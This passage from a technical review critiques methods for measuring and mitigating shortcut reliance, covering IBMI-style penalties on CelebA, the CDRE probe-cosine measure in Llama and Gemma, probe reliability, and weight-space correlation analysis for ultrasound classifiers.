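Judging by the formulas above, a backbone that had stopped encoding sex altogether would have an IBMI of 1, the largest penalty possible. To bring the penalty to zero, the network must keep v at least 22% as long as u and turn it so that its cosine with u is −0.56 or lower. Among people with the same hair color, the women's embeddings must lie further from the blond side than the men's. Minimizing the penalty therefore requires the network to encode sex, and the penalty does not prevent the head from using that information.

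The variance penalty lowered IBMI the most, to 0.025 for ERM, but worst-group accuracy rose only about one point for ERM and fell by 11 to 75 points for the other four methods. The direction g contains part of the class difference, so the network can reduce the variance along g by moving the two classes closer together. As sex becomes harder to read from the embedding, g turns towards u and the penalty increasingly acts on hair color itself. Deng and colleagues likewise attribute the losses to removing information the classifier needed.

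JTT's 0.6% means that it classified one of the 180 blond men correctly. The choice of checkpoint may have contributed to this low accuracy. A classifier that labelled everyone non-blond would have an average accuracy of 87% on the CelebA test set, so selecting a checkpoint by average accuracy can favour one that misclassifies every blond man.

Deng and colleagues saw a similar result when they increased the weight of the within-class penalty to 30. The JTT checkpoint with the best average accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of zero, while the one selected for worst-group accuracy reached 73.9%. They did not determine why JTT is more sensitive than the other methods.

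The within-class centroid penalty was the only one to improve all five methods. When it is zero, men and women with the same hair color have the same mean embedding, so no linear head can give the two sexes different average scores within a class. A linear head can still give them different averages when the squared cosine is zero.

*DISCO* (2025) gives a causal argument for conditioning on the class in this way. Its penalty uses conditional distance correlation, which can also detect differences between groups with equal means.

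The single-run results are better evidence for the order of the three penalties than for the size of the gains. In the main experiments, with three runs each, the within-class penalty raised ERM from 43.9% to 54.6% and LfF from 58.7% to 61.7%. The three LfF runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a result of 82.8% cannot be one of them, and the two sets of results must come from different runs or checkpoints.

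The JTT entry also needs a correction. Its 78.8% matches a run with a penalty weight of 5 in a separate sweep, but the comparison is supposed to use a weight of 20 throughout. At 20, the sweep gives 76.1%, slightly below the result with the squared cosine.

### Worst-group accuracy with the within-class penalty

Training computes the group centroids from each batch of examples. If a batch contains fewer than two examples of a group, the loss uses a running average from earlier batches, which supplies no gradient for that group. This happens often on CelebA, where only about 30% of randomly drawn batches of 128 images would contain two or more blond men. In the other 70%, the penalty can move the embeddings of blond women towards a stored average for blond men, but it cannot move those of blond men.

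Even so, adding the penalty raised or preserved average worst-group accuracy in every configuration that Deng and colleagues report. Because the penalty uses attribute labels, the fairest comparison is with GroupDRO, which also uses them.

| Dataset | GroupDRO | GroupDRO with penalty | Checkpoint selected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 86.3% | 88.0% | worst-group accuracy |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 88.0% | 88.5% | worst-group accuracy |
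| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 89.9% | worst-group accuracy |
| CelebA, smiling | 55.7% | 68.3% | average accuracy |
| UrbanCars | 74.1% | 87.5% | average accuracy |

The smiling task has two spurious attributes, sex and age. The UrbanCars task is to classify a car as an urban or a country model, and its spurious attributes are the background and a second object in the scene. The penalty treats each attribute separately and averages the results, so it does not necessarily align every combination of the two attributes.

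The gains are below two points on the three rows that follow the usual selection rule and above twelve points on the two that do not. Selecting by average accuracy can leave GroupDRO with a poor checkpoint, so some of the large gains may reflect a weak baseline. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the selection rule can distort the comparison. Their UrbanCars results also list identical figures for GroupDRO's average and worst-group accuracy, which would require GroupDRO to be equally accurate on every group.

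The largest gain over any baseline was for ERM on UrbanCars, from 56.7% to 82.7%. In a separate experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained from scratch on ImageNet images, each with a 50% chance of carrying a synthetic watermark. The penalty raised accuracy on a watermark test from 52.6% to 75.6%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 76.0%. Accuracy under four other kinds of shift changed by less than two points, so the benefit was specific to the labelled attribute.

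W-IBMI stopped being informative about errors once training had optimised it. On CelebA with ResNet-18, the penalty brought W-IBMI to 0.001 or less for all six methods, but their worst-group accuracies still ranged from 54.6% to 88.0%. With ResNet-50, GroupDRO's accuracy rose by half a point even though its W-IBMI increased slightly, from 0.019 to 0.022. Deng and colleagues treat a low W-IBMI after training as confirmation that the penalty worked as intended, not as separate evidence that the attribute is gone.

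### New heads trained on biased data

To get evidence that does not reuse the penalty's formula, Deng and colleagues froze each CelebA backbone, replaced its head with a new linear one, and trained that head on the original biased data. This tests whether ordinary training on the embedding would relearn the shortcut. Training the head on balanced data, as in DFR, instead tests whether the embedding contains enough information about hair color.

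They also fitted balanced heads and linear probes for sex. Each cell in the table gives the result without the penalty and then with it. The first three columns show worst-group accuracy, and the last shows the probe's average accuracy.

| Method | Original head | New head, biased data | New head, balanced data | Sex probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9 → 54.6% | 40.0 → 44.6% | 83.3 → 81.3% | 93.2 → 80.0% |
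| LfF | 58.7 → 61.7% | 44.8 → 60.0% | 80.2 → 82.6% | 90.6 → 61.4% |
| JTT | 81.1 → 82.2% | 36.5 → 42.2% | 81.3 → 79.6% | 93.4 → 86.6% |
| DFR | 80.6 → 81.9% | 42.2 → 44.4% | 80.2 → 79.8% | 91.9 → 67.5% |
| DebiAN | 64.4 → 65.4% | 45.4 → 52.6% | 80.0 → 79.6% | 92.8 → 65.2% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3 → 88.0% | 40.7 → 64.1% | 81.3 → 84.4% | 92.5 → 72.2% |

With a biased head, GroupDRO without the penalty falls from 86.3% to 40.7%, almost the same as ERM. Its robustness was largely in the head, as Izmailov and colleagues had concluded from experiments with balanced heads. They also found that refitting the head could not improve the best GroupDRO models, whose last layer was already close to optimal. The results with biased heads also show that a new classifier can rely on the shortcut about as much with a GroupDRO backbone as with an ERM backbone.

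With the penalty, a biased head on GroupDRO's backbone reaches 64.1% worst-group accuracy, a gain of 23.4 points. This gain is large compared with the standard deviations of 2.5 and 3.5, and it is the best evidence that the penalty improved the backbone. The original head's results, 86.3% and 88.0%, differ by only 1.7 points, which is too little to detect the improvement.

The benefit was much smaller for some other methods. ERM gained 4.6 points, with a standard deviation of 5.3 among the penalised runs, and DFR gained 2.2. Both had a W-IBMI of 0.001, which indicates nearly equal centroids, but a new head still misclassified more than half of the worst group.

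One possible reason is that centroids that match on the training images may not match on the test images, especially when one of them is the average of only 1,387 images of blond men. Another is that groups with equal means can still have differently shaped distributions. Deng and colleagues add that the penalty may have changed how easy it is to train a head, so they do not attribute the whole 23-point gain to removing sex information.

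### What remained of sex, and what else was lost

The probe for sex still reached 72.2% accuracy on the GroupDRO backbone after the penalty. The baseline is 61.4% rather than 50%, because a probe that always guessed "woman" would be right for 61.4% of the people in the CelebA test set, by the counts in *ExMap*.

The remaining 11 points must come from information about sex in the embedding other than hair color. Women are the majority among both blond and non-blond people, so even knowing the class label perfectly would not improve on always guessing "woman".

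The lowest probe accuracies are harder to interpret. LfF with the penalty averages 61.4%, exactly what a constant guess would score. But the three runs had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, which means at least one scored below 58%. A probe that does worse than a constant guess is a poor fit, so its accuracy is a weak measure of how much information the embedding contains.

A low probe accuracy also doesn't ensure that a new head will be robust. DFR's penalised backbone has a lower probe accuracy than GroupDRO's, 67.5% against 72.2%, but its biased head does 20 points worse. Ordinary training can also make sex less predictable from embeddings, as Izmailov and colleagues found for many networks learning to classify hair color.

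The penalty also removed information about attributes it did not target. Deng and colleagues fitted probes for 12 CelebA attributes and compared the results with and without the penalty. The table shows four attributes, ordered by how strongly they correlate with sex.

| Attribute | Correlation with sex | ERM | DFR | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 0.11 | 85.5 → 82.8% | 83.0 → 73.1% | 85.9 → 82.5% |
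| Attractive | 0.30 | 78.1 → 72.6% | 77.2 → 64.0% | 77.6 → 68.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 0.68 | 86.5 → 76.7% | 85.3 → 64.5% | 85.5 → 70.2% |
| Lipstick | 0.79 | 89.2 → 76.6% | 87.6 → 59.4% | 88.4 → 67.8% |

*Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* (2018) gives the share of positive labels for each attribute in CelebA. Based on those shares, always guessing the more common label would be right about 53% of the time for lipstick and 61% for heavy makeup. The DFR backbone therefore retained little linearly readable information about either attribute.

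Losses of this kind follow from the penalty's definition. The correlation of 0.79 means that the share of women wearing lipstick is about 80 percentage points higher than the share of men. If the network represents lipstick as a shift of the embedding, the female and male centroids differ by about 80% of that shift. The penalty includes this difference even if the network encodes nothing else about sex. Computing the difference within each class removes the effect of hair color, but not that of a third attribute that correlates with sex.

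This doesn't explain every loss. The black-hair probe lost up to 9.9 points and the open-mouth probe up to 13.2, although both attributes correlate only weakly with sex. Deng and colleagues say that these losses limit any claim that the penalty preserves other information. Unchanged accuracy doesn't always show that information was preserved, either. Accuracy on narrow eyes stayed near 85% for every backbone, but few people in CelebA have that label, so a probe could probably do as well by always predicting no.

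### A new task and further training

To test the practical effect of such losses, Deng and colleagues froze the backbones trained on hair color and fitted new heads to predict smiling. Their probe results for an open mouth are a useful comparison because an open mouth is visually related to smiling. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, from adding the penalty.

| Method | Open-mouth probe | Smiling, average accuracy | Smiling, worst group |
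|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | +0.7 | +0.8 | +2.7 |
| GroupDRO | −0.3 | +2.0 | +5.6 |
| JTT | −4.7 | −0.7 | −3.3 |
| LfF | −5.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| DFR | −7.4 | −1.5 | +0.8 |
| DebiAN | −13.2 | −4.5 | −3.4 |

The two backbones that kept their information about the mouth improved on the new task, and the other four lost average accuracy. This is consistent with the penalty helping by weakening a shortcut and harming by removing features the new task needs. However, the comparison covers only six methods, and DebiAN's penalised runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points in worst-group accuracy.

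The biased-head test keeps the backbone frozen. To test whether the changes would last without that restriction, Deng and colleagues trained the whole of each finished model for another 30 epochs, or passes through the data, on the biased hair-color data, using ordinary ERM without the penalty.

| Method | At the start | After 30 epochs | With penalty, at the start | With penalty, after 30 epochs |
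|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.9% | 54.6% | 42.6% |
| LfF | 58.7% | 46.9% | 61.7% | 46.1% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 42.8% | 82.2% | 44.8% |
| DFR | 80.6% | 43.7% | 81.9% | 63.5% |
| DebiAN | 64.4% | 43.7% | 65.4% | 45.7% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 42.6% | 88.0% | 44.4% |

Most of the robustness disappeared after further training with ERM. GroupDRO with the penalty ended at 44.4%, less than two points above GroupDRO without it. A new head trained on the same penalised backbone had reached 64.1% when the backbone was frozen, so the further training must have made the shortcut easier to use again. Matching the centroids changed the representation at the end of penalised training, but it did not prevent further ERM training from restoring the old one.

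DFR with the penalty is the exception, at 63.5%. However, its three runs had a standard deviation of 12.7 points, and the penalised ERM model, whose backbone comes from much the same procedure, ended at 42.6%. Deng and colleagues read the DFR result as support for combining the penalty with a new head. Since the further training updated backbone and head together, more runs would be needed to tell whether that combination is more durable or whether one or two of the backbones were more durable by chance.

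## CDRE: the cosine between probe directions in two language models

BiasFlow's cosine compares two differences of means. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) instead takes the cosine between the weight vectors of two linear probes, one for the task label and one for the shortcut. The paper, from the ACL Student Research Workshop, studies small language models. Singh calls the measure CDRE and uses it to diagnose harmful shortcuts and to decide when a training penalty is worth adding.

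### The measure and the three shortcuts

At every layer of the network, Singh fits both probes and computes

CDRE = |w_task · w_short| / (‖w_task‖ · ‖w_short‖).

Singh interprets a low value to mean that the network stores the shortcut separately from the direction it uses for the task, and a high value to mean that the two have become entangled. Both vectors are filters rather than patterns. Singh fits them to small balanced sets, of as few as 100 examples, instead of taking them from the model's output layer.

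The models are Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with about a billion parameters each. Llama has 16 layers and embeddings of 2,048 numbers, according to *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025). Gemma's configuration file on Hugging Face lists 26 layers and embeddings of 1,152 numbers.

Singh inserts two of the three shortcuts into SST-2, a set of sentences and phrases from film reviews with positive or negative labels. One makes letter case predict the sentiment, and the other puts a speaker tag at the start of the sentence. The copy of SST-2 on Hugging Face is already in lower case, so the capitalisation shortcut seems to alter only the negative sentences. The third shortcut occurs naturally in MNLI (the MultiNLI dataset from the SCER experiments), where sentence pairs that share many words are more likely to be entailments.

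### Accuracy as the shortcut becomes more common

Singh fine-tunes both models on data with increasing shares of examples that follow the shortcut, up to 99% or more. Singh then tests them on one set that follows the shortcut and a clean set that lacks it or, for lexical overlap, balances it. The robustness gap is the difference in accuracy between the two sets.

Capitalisation lowers clean accuracy the most. At 99% prevalence, Llama's accuracy falls from 93.2% without the shortcut to 49.0%, and Gemma's falls from 91.8% to 60.2%. Llama's result is about chance. If the clean sentences keep their original lower case, a model that used only letter case would label them all positive and be right about half the time.

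The speaker prefix causes a smaller drop in accuracy, with clean accuracies of 86.0% for Llama and 88.2% for Gemma at 99% prevalence. Part of the difference may come from the test, because a clean sentence presumably has no prefix. A model that relies on prefixes then gets no misleading cue and has to use the rest of the sentence. Lower case, in contrast, is itself the cue for a positive review. Sentences with the wrong prefix would be a harder test, more comparable to the capitalisation test.

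On MNLI at 99% prevalence, Llama reaches 95.75% on high-overlap pairs and 81.05% on balanced ones, and Gemma reaches 93.7% and 82.3%. Much of this gap comes from improvement on the high-overlap pairs. Singh describes accuracy on the balanced pairs as eroding or staying flat as prevalence rises, so a wide gap implies less harm here than it does for capitalisation.

### Two sets of CDRE values

Singh tracks CDRE in the deeper layers during training at 99% prevalence. When the shortcut is capitalisation, CDRE rises early and stays high in both models. Singh treats the speaker prefix as a negative control, because a probe can decode it almost perfectly from the embedding while CDRE stays low. Singh concludes from this contrast that decodability alone does not predict failure, and that a shortcut does harm when it becomes aligned with the task direction.

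The paper gives two conflicting sets of values for these runs. The third column below shows the axis range of each training-curve plot in the appendix or main text, and the fourth shows the final value Singh quotes when discussing the penalty. The gap comes from the unpenalised models in the same discussion.

| Shortcut | Model | Plotted CDRE | Quoted final CDRE | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
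| Capitalisation | Llama | 0.255–0.275 | 0.2835 | 30.2 points |
| Capitalisation | Gemma | 0.31–0.34 | 0.2253 | 37.4 points |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 0.09–0.15 | 0.0072 | 14.0 points |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 0.08–0.14 | 0.0085 | 11.5 points |
| Lexical overlap | Llama | 0.10–0.15 | – | 15.0 points |
| Lexical overlap | Gemma | 0.06–0.11 | – | 13.0 points |

For the speaker prefix, the quoted values are about a tenth of the plotted ones. The plotted values are in the same range as those for lexical overlap, which Singh counts as a case of entanglement, so the claim that CDRE is near zero for the speaker prefix holds only for the quoted values. The two sets also differ on capitalisation, where Gemma's value is higher than Llama's in the plot but lower in the quoted figures. Singh may have computed the two sets at different layers, on different examples or in different runs.

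The plotted values are reasonable evidence for CDRE as a rough diagnostic. Capitalisation has by far the highest CDRE and the largest gaps, while the other two shortcuts have similar CDRE and similar gaps. But with these values, the speaker prefix no longer works as a negative control, because its gaps are only 1.0 and 1.5 points smaller than those for lexical overlap.

The quoted values preserve the control, but they are ambiguous. Two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.018 in 2,048 dimensions and about 0.024 in 1,152 dimensions. Both speaker-prefix values are below these averages, which is compatible with two unrelated directions but also with two probes too noisy to reveal a relation.

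Singh also suggests that CDRE can rise before robustness falls, which would make it useful as an early warning. The plots for each shortcut show final accuracy at several prevalences and CDRE over time at 99% prevalence. Establishing which changes first would require clean accuracy at the same checkpoints as CDRE.

### A penalty on correlated projections

The training penalty does not use CDRE directly. It projects each embedding z onto the two probe directions and penalises the correlation between the two projections. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the embeddings, this correlation is

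corr = w_taskᵀ Σ w_short / (‖w_task‖_Σ · ‖w_short‖_Σ).

This is also a cosine, but it uses Σ to define the inner product. It equals the Euclidean cosine for every pair of directions only if the embedding varies equally in all directions.

The first two-dimensional example shows how much CDRE can differ from the correlation between the probes' projections. Its covariance matrix has rows (2, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.25). When fitted to balanced data, the class probe is (1, 0) and the attribute probe is (0, 1), so CDRE is zero. But their projections have a correlation of 0.9/√(2 · 1.25), or 0.57, on the original data. If we keep the class probe and turn the attribute probe until the correlation is zero, the attribute probe points along (−0.9, 2) and CDRE rises to 0.41. Minimising the penalty can therefore increase the CDRE that Singh reports.

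Much of the correlation comes from the data. At 99% prevalence, label and shortcut agree in almost every training example. Two projections that each recovered their own label perfectly would have a correlation of 0.98, even if the network kept class and shortcut separate. On ordinary training batches, the penalty can therefore reach zero only if at least one projection stops following its label. Computing the correlation within each class or using balanced batches would avoid this.

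In the capitalisation runs, the penalty also lowered CDRE, from 0.2835 to 0.0738 for Llama and from 0.2253 to 0.0542 for Gemma, but the robustness gaps were still 20.3 and 27.3 points. These gaps are wider than those of the unpenalised speaker-prefix models, whose CDRE is at least as high on the plotted scale. A low CDRE after penalised training is therefore poor evidence that a model has become robust, much like a low W-IBMI after training with BiasFlow's penalty. The fall in CDRE could mean either that the shortcut became harder to read from the embedding or that it only moved relative to the task probe.

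### Results with the penalty

Singh compares the penalty with ordinary fine-tuning and JTT at 99% prevalence. Each cell gives clean accuracy, with the robustness gap in brackets.

| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | CDRE penalty | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 69.6% (30.2) | 79.6% (20.3) | 67.9% (32.0) |
| Capitalisation | Gemma | 61.2% (37.4) | 71.2% (27.3) | 62.7% (36.1) |
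| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% (14.0) | 85.8% (14.2) | 88.1% (11.9) |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% (11.5) | 88.0% (11.6) | 88.9% (9.1) |
| Lexical overlap | Llama | 80.2% (15.0) | 90.2% (4.8) | 81.6% (14.1) |
| Lexical overlap | Gemma | 81.3% (13.0) | 91.3% (2.6) | 81.6% (11.6) |

The penalty appears to work well for two of the shortcuts and to have no effect on the third. Singh attributes the difference to the low initial CDRE of the speaker-prefix models, which left little to correct. That explanation fits the quoted CDRE values but not the plotted ones, which are similar for the speaker prefix and lexical overlap even though the penalty's results for the two are very different.

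All four successful runs improve clean accuracy by exactly 10.0 points, and both speaker-prefix runs lose exactly 0.2. Equal gains are surprising across two models and two tasks, especially since one task leaves much more room for improvement. Even if the true gains were equal, sampling error should make the measured gains differ. The MNLI accuracies of 95.75% and 81.05% are consistent with a test set of 2,000 pairs, and with that many pairs the measured value of a true 10-point gain would have a standard deviation of at least 0.7 points across test samples. The published figures are not enough to explain the agreement. Interpreting it would require the models' individual predictions or repeated runs.

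Llama's baseline is also uncertain. Its clean accuracy with capitalisation at 99% prevalence is 49.0% in the sweep but 69.6% in the comparison of methods. If these are two runs of the same set-up, they differ by about twice the penalty's gain. Gemma's two figures, 60.2% and 61.2%, are only one point apart.

On MNLI, the penalised models reach 90.2% and 91.3% on balanced pairs. Since ordinary training loses little or no accuracy on these pairs as prevalence rises, the penalised models may be scoring higher than the same models would if trained on unbiased data. Removing a shortcut should at best restore the accuracy of unbiased training, so an unbiased baseline in the same table would be a useful check.

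The main results come from one random seed, 42. Two appendix figures add lighter curves, which the captions describe as runs with three other seeds. However, in the headings and legends these curves are labeled "illustrative" and only the seed-42 curves are labeled "observed", so it is unclear whether the lighter curves are measurements. They cover the prevalence sweep and how CDRE changes during training, but not the penalty. The results with the penalty therefore have no published estimate of variation between seeds.

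JTT is a weak competitor here because, as Singh points out, it relies on the mistakes of a first model, and with capitalisation the first Llama model misclassified only 7 of 10,000 training sentences. At 99% prevalence, about 100 of those sentences lack the shortcut, so the model classified at least 93 of these correctly, probably by memorising some of them. The first models made more errors on MNLI, 92 for Llama and 291 for Gemma, but JTT still gained little.

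Singh writes that JTT often falls below the baseline, but in the table it does so only once, for Llama with capitalisation. JTT is the best of the three methods in both speaker-prefix runs, so the first-stage model did make errors there for JTT to correct. The number of first-stage errors also depends on how long that model trains. The penalty uses shortcut labels, which JTT does not need in training, so GroupDRO would be a closer comparison.

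### Probes fitted to correlated data

The cosine between two probes, like the pooled cosine, can be high because of the data used to fit the probes. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives an example from CelebA. Separately trained concept vectors point in similar directions if the concepts often occur together, such as a beard and a mustache, and in opposite directions if they rarely occur together.

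Kumar and colleagues proved that an attribute probe can pick up class features that are not needed to predict the attribute. Their proof covers max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Unregularised logistic regression approaches the same solution when the data are linearly separable. If the class also predicts the attribute among the examples nearest the boundary, tilting the probe towards the class coordinate moves those examples further from the boundary.

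In a two-dimensional example of this, the first coordinate encodes the class and the second the attribute. Examples with a = +1 lie at (1, 1) and (1, 3) if they follow the correlation and at (−1, 2) if they are exceptions, with mirror images for a = −1. The mean differences for class and attribute are then orthogonal. A probe along (0, 1) predicts the attribute perfectly, and the nearest examples are 1 away from its decision boundary. A probe along (1, 2) is also perfect but increases that distance to 1.34, so the max-margin probe takes this direction. The task probe is (1, 0), so CDRE is 0.45.

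The tilt arises because the examples nearest the boundary all follow the correlation. This is typical of correlated data, since the larger groups contain more examples and therefore more unusual ones. In a balanced set, the groups should on average come about equally close to the boundary, so there is no systematic reason for a tilt.

Experiments by Kumar and colleagues support this. They trained a classifier on MultiNLI sentences without negation words, so that it had no reason to represent negation, and then fitted a probe for negation to its embeddings. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the probe's data, the probe was about 50% accurate, correctly indicating that the embeddings did not represent negation. The probe's accuracy rose as the correlation increased.

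Removing the probe's directions one after another, as in INLP, reduced the classifier to guessing at every correlation level tested except zero. The same paper also proposes training a reference probe within a single class, so that the probe cannot use the class to make its predictions. Comparing CDRE with the cosine from such a probe would be an easy check.

Singh's balanced probe set is therefore a good answer to the main objection, provided that it contains all four combinations of label and shortcut in equal numbers. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) instead estimates the two directions together and assumes they are orthogonal. That assumption may help with removing a concept, but it would make CDRE always zero.

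### What a balanced probe set leaves open

Balancing label and shortcut does not remove other features that accompany either. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied this with an image network and 148 concepts, training each probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. Because the network's representations have so many dimensions, every probe separated its 100 training images perfectly.

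They then trained a second probe for each concept to recognise images that the first had wrongly classified as containing it, such as scenes without a horse that the horse probe accepted. Although their training images did not contain the concept, the second probes detected it in new images with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the originals. The two probes for a concept had an average cosine of 0.62, so the originals had learned much of the concept's usual context. In Singh's experiments, pairs of sentences with high overlap may likewise differ from other pairs in length or wording, and a balanced set would not correct for that.

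The size of the probe set matters too. If one probe has a cosine of c₁ with its ideal direction and the other has a cosine of c₂, and their errors are unrelated, the expected cosine between them is roughly

c₁ · c₂ · (true cosine).

With c₁ = c₂ = 0.5, a true cosine of 0.4 would be measured as 0.1. A hundred examples in 1,152 or 2,048 dimensions could easily produce errors of this size, and high probe accuracy does not rule them out. CDRE could then differ between two shortcuts because one is easier to estimate, or change during training because the probes become more precise.

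Balancing also changes what the task probe represents. A probe fitted to balanced data finds the best way to read the label from the embedding, much like the new head in DFR. The model's own output layer was trained on the biased data and may use the embedding differently. In the first two-dimensional example, balanced probes have a CDRE of zero even though the ERM head relies heavily on the attribute.

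CDRE may still work better in a language model than this example suggests. Singh probes every layer, and in the deeper ones the embedding presumably reflects the answer the model is about to give. If that answer follows the shortcut, the embedding's representations of the label and the shortcut could merge, and both probes could detect this. That would fit the high CDRE with capitalisation. Testing this explanation requires changing the embedding and observing the output, because a cosine between probes only describes where information lies.

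### Decodability, alignment and use

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran such a test on Llama-2-7B. They looked for the direction that represents a person's year of birth, using names of people born between 1900 and 1999. To test a direction, they took the embedding of one name, replaced its component along that direction with another name's component, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's.

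They compared probes with a direction trained specifically to make this replacement work. An ordinary least-squares probe predicted the birth year best on the examples used to fit it, but it was 84.7 degrees from the trained direction, a cosine of about 0.09, and replacing the component along it was not measurably better than leaving the embedding alone. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, was 26.3 degrees from the trained direction and nearly matched its effect. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, the angles were 89.8 degrees for the least-squares probe and 28.9 degrees for the ridge probe.

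The cause is visible in the formula for the probe's weight along a principal component of the embeddings,

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the strength of the ridge penalty and n the number of examples. Without the penalty, a component with very little variance gets a large weight even if its covariance with the target is tiny. The probe then points mostly along components that the network ignores.

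So a near-zero cosine between such a probe and another direction is not evidence that the network represents the two separately. Even a genuine CDRE of 0.007 for the speaker prefix would not show that the model does not use the prefix. Emneby and colleagues caution that their theory covers regression probes for continuous targets, not logistic probes. They also had about two examples per dimension for Llama, and a set of 100 examples has far fewer per dimension, so the size of the effect may be quite different for CDRE.

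High alignment can also mislead, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found with Gemma-2-9B in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied a truth probe in a task where the model has to answer "True" or "False" after an instruction to deceive. They took candidate directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits an embedding into many rarely active features. They ranked these features once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature.

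Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, far more than expected by chance, but the correlation between the full rankings was only 0.10. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. On data not used for the rankings, and with slightly larger sets, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. Alignment with a probe therefore gives some information about which features the model uses, but it does not identify many of those that matter most.

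The forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, published in August 2026, compares probes with fine-tuning more directly. The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and 37 text features, including capital letters. In each of 1,326 contests, two features agreed perfectly in the training data, and the test separated them to see which one the classifier had learned. How often a feature won with probes on the original model was only weakly related to how often it won with fine-tuning. The distance between mean embeddings predicted the winner well for probes and less well for fine-tuning.

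Singh probes models after fine-tuning, so this does not directly contradict the CDRE results, but it does suggest that probing the original model would be a poor way to predict which shortcut it will learn during fine-tuning. The post's author describes its rigour as limited and thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%.

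If a shortcut is artificial, we can measure a model's reliance on it without a probe by editing the shortcut in the input. Kumar and colleagues changed the length of synthetic sentences, where length was the spurious attribute, and recorded how much the predicted probability moved. They compared the result with a score based on accuracy in the rare groups, and found correlations of 0.83 and 0.95 at two levels of label noise. The same test would suit capitalisation and speaker prefixes, since changing either leaves the review's sentiment intact, and would give a direct measure of reliance to compare with CDRE.

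## Comparing classifier weights with metadata and concept directions

Two recent diagnostics use the weights of the model's own head, which BiasFlow's cosine and CDRE leave out. Weight Space Correlation (WSC) analysis compares these weights with those of heads trained to predict metadata, such as scanner type. BEE compares them with text embeddings of concepts, such as "firefighter". Both are mainly used to examine a trained classifier, whereas SCER uses a similar alignment as a training penalty.

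In the first two-dimensional example, comparing classifier weights with a metadata head distinguishes the two heads, which embedding cosines could not do. If we use the least-squares probe for the attribute, (0.19, 1), as the metadata head, its cosine is 0.96 with the ERM head (1, 2.05) and 0.19 with the balanced head (1, 0).

### Heads for planes and scanners

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (Wong, Pegios and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed for ultrasound. The first task is to recognise which of four standard views (planes) a fetal image shows: the head, abdomen, femur or thorax. The images come from three scanner models, and the choice of scanner should not affect the answer. The method has four steps.

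1. Train a ResNet-50 to classify the plane.
2. Freeze the backbone and fit a new linear head for each metadata variable, such as scanner or hospital.
3. Find the principal components of the training embeddings, and keep enough of them to explain 99% of the variance, with a minimum of 50.
4. Project the weight vectors of all the heads onto these components, and compute the cosine between each plane's vector and each scanner's vector.

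The projection in step 4 removes the parts of the weights that have no effect on predictions. Training changes a head's weights only by adding multiples of embeddings, so the weights mostly keep their random starting values in directions where the embeddings do not vary. These leftover values lengthen the weight vectors without changing how the head ranks the classes from one image to the next. If they account for half of each vector's squared length, two vectors whose useful parts have a cosine of 0.8 have an overall cosine of only 0.4.

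Projecting to fewer dimensions also makes chance alignments larger. For two random vectors, the standard deviation of the cosine rises from about 0.02 in 2,048 dimensions to 0.14 in 50. Wong and colleagues therefore compared heads trained for different tasks to get a reference distribution, which was narrow and centred on zero.

However, those heads came from separately trained networks, so their coordinates need not correspond. Two such heads could have a cosine near zero even if their tasks were closely related. Heads fitted to the same embedding with shuffled metadata labels would give a better reference.

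A smaller problem is that adding the same vector to the weights of all four planes changes every cosine with the scanners without changing any predictions. Subtracting the average weight vector from each head before comparing the heads would remove this ambiguity.

On the full dataset, the new scanner head reached 76.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 91.4%. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. The embedding therefore encoded the scanner, but the cosines between planes and scanners were low. Wong and colleagues also trained a multitask network to predict the plane and all the metadata together. It predicted the scanner with 96.9% accuracy, and its cosines between planes and scanners were also low.

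### Shortcuts induced on purpose

Wong and colleagues made two smaller datasets to check that the measure responds to a shortcut. The balanced dataset has 300 images for every combination of plane and scanner. In the biased dataset, most images of each plane come from a single scanner.

| Plane | Voluson S | V830 | E10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 150 | 150 | 658 |
| Head | 150 | 700 | 150 |
| Femur | 700 | 150 | 150 |
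| Thorax | 700 | 150 | 150 |

The cosines between planes and scanners stayed within the reference distribution when the data were balanced. They rose when the data were biased, and more so in the multitask network than in the network trained only on planes.

This shows that the cosine responds to a correlation in the data, but it is less clear that the plane classifier had learned a shortcut. Its accuracy was 98.3% with the biased data and 99.0% with the balanced data. Based on the counts in the table, a classifier that used only the scanner would identify the plane correctly 52% of the time. The network must therefore have used the anatomy in most cases, and information about the scanner could have improved its accuracy only slightly. Accuracy on the rare combinations, such as a thorax imaged with the V830, would test reliance on the scanner more directly.

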